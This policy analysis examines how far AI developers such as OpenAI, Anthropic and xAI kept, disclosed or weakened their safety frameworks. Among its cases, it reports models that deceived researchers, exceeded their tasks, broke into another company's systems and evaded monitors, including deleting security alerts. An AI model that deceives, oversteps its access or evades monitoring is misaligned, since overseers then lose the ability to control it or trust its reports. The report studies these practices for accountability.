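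Another problem is that a company can decide when its own obligations begin if "deployment" depends on how it labels a release. Companies have good reasons to try a model on a small group first, and requiring a complete model card for 100 trusted testers would discourage them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was well past that stage when Google gave it to every free user, and a definition based on who can obtain the model would have counted that as deployment.

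A "material increase" in capability is harder to define. Benchmarks improve at different rates, and a model that gets much better at solving puzzles may be little better at helping someone make biological weapons. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by stating, before it knows the results, which tests it will use and how large an improvement will trigger a new evaluation. It could also publish a short explanation whenever it decides that an update needs no new tests. Google gave such an explanation for Deep Think and OpenAI gave one for GPT-4.1, but only after people asked.

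### How common the gaps are

Nobody seems to have published a release-by-release count of how often Western developers disclose dangerous-capability results. Wang and colleagues come closest, finding that five of 16 companies reported safety evaluations, but they counted companies rather than releases. The eight releases above can't be used to estimate a rate, because critics had singled out five of them and the other three were included for contrast. They do show that a company's record can vary within weeks. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card and two stronger models with a card, so a general inability to produce cards doesn't explain the lapse.

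Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. They criticised "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, particularly the lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

System cards also vary widely in how much detail they give. In one of its cards, Anthropic spends more than 20 pages on tests of biology, autonomy and hacking, including whether the model can design DNA that evades screening by DNA synthesis companies. Grok 4's entire card is about eight pages long. Kahn and Nolan found the card for Meta's Llama 4 similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been criticised. A long card can still omit the most important test, but readers are more likely to notice the omission.

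xAI's cards improved in at least one respect in 2026. For Grok 4.5, xAI stated that it had run its evaluations on the final deployed version unless it noted otherwise, which removes the doubt about versions that affected the Grok 4 card. It also added tests of whether the model could carry out biological tasks as an agent, as well as answer questions about biology. The next card, for Grok 4.6, covers the same dangers, but SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, describes its main purpose as showing what the model can do and where it is most useful. The company lists help with AI research among the model's new strengths, while Google's framework treats the same ability as a danger to test for.

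## Whether developers obeyed their own thresholds

In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit on lying the company had set a week earlier. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, on the most natural reading, its framework required. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a more capable model, Astra, and in September it cancelled the release of Astra's successor. The framework partly explains the slowdown, but OpenAI gave other reasons for the cancellation.

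### How to check a threshold

To check whether a developer obeyed a threshold, an outsider starts, as with test results, from the wording in force on the day of release. The outsider then establishes whether the model met the condition that triggers the rule, and looks for dated evidence that the company did what the rule required. For rules that apply before release, to training or to use by the company's own staff, the outsider has to use the wording in force at that earlier date.

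OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger. A "high" model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A "critical" model would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, so overruling the group would not in itself break the framework.

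### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the limits on all three hacking tests. The most realistic test required complete attacks on simulated networks. The model succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", so nobody disputes that the high rating applied.

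A high rating in cybersecurity requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI gave plenty of evidence about its safeguards against misuse. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up automated monitors and required identity checks for some users. It also disclosed that testers had found six ways to reliably defeat one of the monitors, and that the UK AI Security Institute had devised another method in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the combined safeguards were still sufficient, a decision the framework leaves to OpenAI.

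Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January, so the Midas Project was also alleging that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

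Four passages in the framework bear on the question.

| Passage | What it provides | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a high cybersecurity rating | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Risks for the same rating | A model that can bypass OpenAI's controls is a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
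| Entry on long-range autonomy | A possible duty to report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also high or critical in any category | OpenAI's, weakly |
| Arguments that safeguards are sufficient | The model's lack of autonomy is one possible argument | The critics' |

The list of required safeguards contains other conditions, such as the restriction to large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had meant autonomy to be a condition too, that list was the obvious place to include it.

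OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards respond to the risks in the neighbouring column, and OpenAI described the danger of a model escaping its controls as arising together with long-range autonomy. A model without that autonomy might not need safeguards against that danger. Also, if a high cybersecurity rating already required misalignment safeguards, the separate entry on autonomy would add little for cybersecurity. It would still add something for biology, where a high rating alone doesn't require misalignment safeguards.

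The list of arguments suggests that the requirement would still apply to a developer whose model lacks autonomy, but that the developer could satisfy it by demonstrating that lack. This reading reconciles the passages better. Under it, OpenAI would have had to make its case in a written safeguards report, with evidence and an assessment of the remaining risk, for the Safety Advisory Group to review.

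That case would have been hard to prove, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability. Outside testing gave this view some support. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios and failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong.

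Other results pointed the opposite way. OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. It had been told to attack the network, so this is evidence of ability and not of any inclination to misbehave, but evading monitoring is the danger that the disputed safeguards address.

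OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading.

If they did apply, OpenAI probably had not met the requirement. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The framework does not define "large-scale", but the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which suggests that the use was extensive.

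OpenAI might have argued that it had met its standard for misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, says the standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a model escaping human control and causing severe harm. The commentary calls this "super vague" because it would suit any level of danger. A company could claim to have met such a standard with little protection or a lot.

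Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The earlier commentary, written before the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a high cybersecurity rating, but qualifies this with "probably". The text was therefore less clear than Calvin suggested, though the critics' reading still fits it better.

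The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the unclear rule before the release, which is right on either reading of the rule. OpenAI had time to do so. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, published before the release, that it was already planning as though each new model could reach the high level. OpenAI most likely broke the rule as written, although it may sincerely have intended a narrower one.

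### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule was much easier to check. As Gallagher describes it, the August 2025 framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The model had exceeded the limit by almost 22 percentage points, and xAI deployed it anyway.

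xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. There could be a good reason for such an exemption, because a programmer rarely pressures a coding tool to lie. But a company that wants an exemption should write it into the rule before it knows the score. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control is greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. An agent that falsely reports having tested its code, for example, could cause damage before its user notices.

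Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, an "honesty rate" of 49% and places it "just below the threshold". These descriptions conflict, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time may have lied in the other 51% of cases, which would break the rule. The comparison with the threshold makes sense only if 49% is the rate of lying, so Grok 4.1 probably complied by one percentage point.

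With a margin that small, a repeat of the test might have given the opposite result. The limit was also lenient, since a model could lie in almost half the tests and still pass. xAI deserves credit for setting a number that outsiders could compare with a score, which they cannot do with OpenAI's standard of "sufficiently" reducing a risk.

### The pause in work on Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while taking a hacking test. The model responsible was not Astra, but the incident affected how OpenAI handled Astra a few weeks later.

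On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue under closer monitoring.

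The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that has reached the critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. For a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level, the framework requires added protections during development. OpenAI did add them, so its response in early August was consistent with the framework if Astra belonged in the forecast category. With GPT-5.3-Codex, however, OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to apply the rules for the higher rating. The same approach would have required a complete halt to Astra's development.

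OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had introduced new security requirements and, on 28 August, restarted its largest paused training run. OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were the critical standard, which would have ended any duty to halt. But the announcement gives no date for OpenAI's adoption of such a standard, so an outsider cannot tell whether all the work that continued in August was permissible.

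OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. This was an expectation rather than a promise, but the update would have settled what a critical standard required before OpenAI needed one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress.

The framework was only one reason for the slowdown. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. This training method rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI attributed its general slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The framework calls for a review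 when safeguards fail, not a pause in training, so the incident seems to explain the two-week pause better than the framework does.

The restrictions on Astra itself are easier to attribute to the framework. OpenAI said they resulted directly from its finding about the critical threshold. It also started monitoring every use of Astra with tools on the day of that finding, whereas it required monitoring of other powerful models only during training and evaluations. OpenAI might have taken similar steps without a framework, but the threshold gave it a stated reason to act before it was sure of the danger.

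OpenAI reported that these steps brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. This is evidence against the prediction that companies will keep only the promises that require little sacrifice. The strength of that evidence is uncertain, because OpenAI released the model 27 days after first announcing the restrictions and did not say when it would otherwise have done so. The details also come from OpenAI, and outsiders could not see which work had stopped.

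A critical rating does not prohibit release if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI judged them sufficient on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to a limited group. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had the evidence to defend its judgement, but another reviewer could have weighed that evidence differently.

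The safeguards for Astra also went well beyond those for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI now required an alignment test before internal use. If its monitors raised the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These requirements are close to what the Midas Project thought OpenAI was obliged to do in February. OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that the weakness was in its internal testing. The breach shows that the risk behind the disputed clause was real, but not that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, since a different model was involved.

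### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was less prone to laziness than GPT-6 Astra, but not good enough at staying within the limits of its task or at telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during testing, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

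Jain did not mention any of the framework's thresholds. Its main categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and none of them covers a model's honesty with users or respect for their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise has separate chapters for alignment and for the tests the framework requires.

The framework could still have mattered indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, it also needed safeguards against misalignment. To show that such safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI can argue, among other things, that the model reliably follows instructions and shows minimal signs of deception. Poor results on these points would have weakened the case for release. This is a plausible explanation for the decision, but OpenAI has not given it.

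There is also a commercial explanation. Customers would soon notice an agent that exceeded its instructions or misreported its work, so OpenAI had reason to withhold the model even without a safety framework. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that companies will tightly control the qualities buyers can judge for themselves. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it waited, and it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 50 days after the cancellation.

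Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news", but wanted others to be able to determine how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model narrowly failed a demanding test or was plainly unfit for release.

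### Decisions that leave no public trace

All these cases became public because a company published a score, a note in a system card or an announcement. Neither they nor the disputed releases without system cards can show how often developers comply, because watchdogs look for breaches and companies have good reason to publicise their restraint.

Outsiders are least able to detect a rating that is too low, because a model that never officially reaches a threshold never triggers the rule. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. OpenAI resisted this pressure when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a higher rating than it could prove was necessary. But a company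 can also avoid a burdensome duty by accepting the rating and reading the attached conditions narrowly, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing.

Most of the documents that would resolve such disputes are internal. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they would include any safeguards report on misalignment, the Safety Advisory Group's advice and the evidence behind its view of the model's autonomy. For Astra, a dated list of paused and continuing work would show whether development stopped when the framework required it to. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can therefore check whether OpenAI followed its framework more closely than any of the trackers can.

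## Whether the promises were weakened afterwards

A developer can close the gap between promise and practice by weakening the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally.

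### How to compare versions

The first step is to collect every version of a framework, because a company's website may feature only the current one. METR keeps the versions in date order. Anthropic also lists its own, and for some updates it publishes a redline, a copy that marks every change. By May 2026 it had published redlines for four of its seven updates, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite, so a redline might have shown only that almost everything had changed.

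The next step is to match each duty in the old text with its counterpart in the new one and note the trigger, the required action, the exceptions and who decides. A duty may also have moved to a separate document the company wrote for legal compliance.

A footnote can weaken a promise made in the main text. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the level 3 security standard requires that employees, among others, be unable to steal a model's weights. But a footnote excludes any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal them. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

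Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it applied the narrowed standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick to defeat the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it rewrote the standard in October 2024. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic releases models so often that most revisions will fall near a release. It counts for more when the new wording changes what the company must do for that release.

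Companies choose what to include in their change logs, so a log may omit a weakened commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the policy's successive exceptions for dangerous competitors. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The October change log lists eleven notable changes but omits this one.

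In the same update, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because short deadlines led to rushed work. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not established the safety margin the policy required, and it replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. In both cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it. Doubling the interval was a much larger change than a three-day delay called for, but Anthropic's candour allows outsiders to weigh its reasons.

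Stelling and colleagues found that some industry commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a change log and stated reasons.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until level 3 security was in place.

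The exception for competitors was in a footnote near the end. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. The promise was therefore conditional from the start, but the executive summary did not mention any condition.

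The first of the Anthropic *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) texts, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Restrict the model and pause training of equally capable ones | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker |
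| Level 3 protections against misuse for weapons | Required | Maintain or improve | Unchanged |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended to the industry | Weaker |
| Model able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that Anthropic has controlled the risk from misaligned goals | No such threshold | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Omitted | Narrower |
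| Sabotage by a model | No separate category | Separate category, with regular reporting | Stronger |
| Published risk assessment | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | Report every three to six months, covering some internal models | Stronger |
| Published outside review | Not required | Required for a "highly capable" model if the public report is heavily redacted | Stronger, but only at a very high threshold |

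Both remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. One duty applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it must match them. A single careless competitor close behind would therefore release Anthropic from both. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

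This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. That promise made no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can reply that the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and it did explain. But a company that can change both its thresholds and how it responds when a model crosses them can make the Seoul promise meaningless without formally withdrawing from it.

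On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold based on that ability, and the timing looks convenient. Crossing the threshold would have required level 3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced, and a written case about misaligned goals, but it would not have forced a pause. Anthropic had just published a report on much the same subject as that case, the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

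### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still choose to pause in situations the policy did not cover. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which gives outsiders almost nothing to check. Version 3.2 was a clearer improvement because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

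Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons stricter in one way and looser in another. It now includes weapons comparable in destructiveness to the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas the earlier wording concerned far more destructive ones. But to meet the threshold, a model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, when previously it had to "significantly help" a team of experts.

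Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. A large speedup from AI tools no longer counts as crossing it if the speedup only offsets a slowdown with other causes. The same threshold decides when Anthropic must commission an outside review and when its remaining duties to delay can apply, so narrowing it postpones both. Version 3.4 also guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Two hundred readers are still a real check, but Anthropic had been relying on employees to object if the public version concealed too much.

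### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's account

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before it finished. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic concluded that it might not be able to provide the higher levels of protection alone. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

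The last of these reasons is weaker than it sounds. In version 2.2, nine months earlier, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". To show how hard they are to achieve, it now cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible". But that finding is about RAND's security level 5, and the new policy recommends security closer to level 4. Version 2.2 had also cited RAND's work on protecting model weights.

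Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives a more personal explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect such a model from state attackers in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.

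Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have done the company extreme damage with, in Karnofsky's view, little public benefit. As a result, he felt pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, and he felt similar pressure when judging whether safeguards were on track. He expects risk reports to be more honest if their conclusions no longer trigger such severe consequences.

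Karnofsky's account is valuable because outsiders can rarely observe this kind of pressure and companies have little reason to disclose it. But he is also defending a decision he led, and one reader objected that he has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. Even if he is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental and that reviewers with enough expertise and no conflicts of interest are hard to find.

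Karnofsky also believes Anthropic would not have made its models resistant to misuse for biological weapons without something like the old policy. The work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, but the goal was achievable. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, tries to repeat this success with difficult targets that the company thinks it can reach. He concedes that failure now risks embarrassment and poor performance reviews, a milder penalty than a halt to training.

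### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, a minimum that Anthropic's footnote did not set.

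OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, two months after reporting persuasion tests for Deep Research. The same revision added research categories for newer concerns, including models that deliberately hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

Google DeepMind had introduced a looser condition in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all relevant developers use them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not specify what it would have to establish before relying on this condition. Changes like this can easily be missed in a checklist, and METR still credited Google with conditions for halting both deployment and development in its December 2025 comparison. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse its "backsliding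 on pause commitments", but credited it for extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used internally.

Meta's original threshold already depended on what rival products offered. The institute lists Meta among the companies that weakened their pause pledges. It also credits Meta with a more detailed account of how risks arise and with provisions on loss of control.

These changes differ more than the institute's summary suggests. Anthropic removed a general duty, while OpenAI kept its duty and added a conditional exception. OpenAI slowed Astra 16 months after adding the exception, so a conditional promise can still restrain a company.

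The exceptions are dangerous in combination. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to fall across the industry. Suppose two careful companies each promise to stay safer than any rival whose conduct they cite to justify weakening their own safeguards. If a third company releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, both may lower theirs to just above that level and still keep their promises.

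### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic argues against a unilateral pause on the grounds that the danger depends on every developer. If the most careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. He thinks a company that paused without strong evidence of danger would look alarmist and persuade nobody.

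This could be true, but it assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its own progress does not make them hurry. Every leading developer could believe both things about itself, in which case none would pause. Williams and Freund also think that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted wider action, whereas a report in which a company admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway would attract less attention. Karnofsky accepts that it might be right for Anthropic to pause alone in some future circumstances, but he does not believe that he can define them well enough to commit the company in advance.

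Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to support it, on balance. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that the company would not keep. If their doubt was justified, the old commitment would have led to decoupling, which Anthropic avoided by changing the policy before it had to pause.

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid such admissions because they destroy the value of the policy, and some people did lose trust. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had insisted that the policy bound the company. Another argued that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one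 not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such proposal required well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under verifiable terms. None defined what would trigger the pause or end it. These terms are consistent with the view that only joint action would work, but they require nothing of any company until the others agree.

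### Learning or retreat

Early frameworks were partly guesses, so a company that never revised its rules would probably be keeping some bad ones. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring level 3 safeguards for models that reached a certain level of autonomy. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since decided that this one was too low.

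A revision is easier to accept as learning if the company can identify what it has found out since making the promise. Anthropic can do this only partly for version 3.0. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and one critic had long argued that the higher security levels were unachievable. But Anthropic did learn from experience how ambiguous its test results would be, and how the threat of a pause could distort its judgement of them.

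It also matters whether the company changed the rule before it knew that keeping it would be a burden. Version 3.0 looks fairly good by this measure, since Karnofsky began pressing for it in February 2025 and no model had officially reached the thresholds that he feared would force a pause. The footnote about insiders looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard days before having to meet it.

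The new rule should address the same danger as the old one, and some possible result should still stop the company. Risk reports may alert the public that states could steal a model, but they do not make the model harder to steal. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unilateral commitments. Until Anthropic clarifies this, version 3.0 is weaker on pausing than the previous version, though it improves disclosure.

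Anthropic has said it will try not to lower a goal in its roadmap simply because it cannot reach it, so the roadmap will provide better evidence of how the company treats promises that become inconvenient. In April 2026, it reported meeting two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Another goal is to become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. Anthropic could miss that goal, and outsiders could then see whether it reported the failure or rewrote the goal.

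## How the gap differs between China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere

Most leading Chinese developers never made the promises to pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have weakened. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed only a Chinese pledge, which covers safety tests but sets no thresholds, and neither had published a safety framework by June 2026. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the Seoul commitments, but had published no framework by the end of 2025. But the difference is not simply between China and the West. Mistral in France did no better, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates wrote a more complete framework than several American companies.

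### Two scores for each company

A fair comparison across countries needs two scores. The first measures each company against its own promises and can reveal decoupling. DeepSeek, for example, did not break the Seoul commitments by publishing no framework, because it never signed them. The second measures every company against the same standard, whatever it promised, so that a company cannot look exemplary just by promising nothing.

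The table gives both for ten developers outside North America. The common standard is the Seoul text's central requirement, to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks. The last column gives the overall score, out of 4.3, from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Company | Country | Pledges signed | Framework promised at Seoul | Framework with thresholds? | Index score |
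|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | Seoul and Chinese | Not published | No | 0.88 |
| MiniMax | China | Seoul and Chinese | Not published | No | Not covered |
| 01.AI | China | Seoul and Chinese | Not published | No | Not covered |
| Alibaba | China | Chinese | No such promise | No | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | China | Chinese | No such promise | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Seoul | Not published | No | 0.33 |
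| Naver | South Korea | Seoul | Published | No | Not covered |
| Samsung | South Korea | Seoul | Different document | No | Not covered |
| G42 | UAE | Seoul | Published | Yes | Not covered |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | UAE | Seoul | Not published | No | Not covered |

The index is an imperfect standard for comparing companies across countries. Two of its 37 indicators concern participation in G7 and EU schemes, and none concerns the Chinese pledge. But the index may also give Chinese companies too much credit, because the institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation.

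The five American companies in the index score 1.78 on average, and the three Chinese companies 0.74. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, and xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. This fits the bottom of the ranking, where one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, but it understates the difference at the top, where the best four companies are all American.

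### China's AI Safety Commitments

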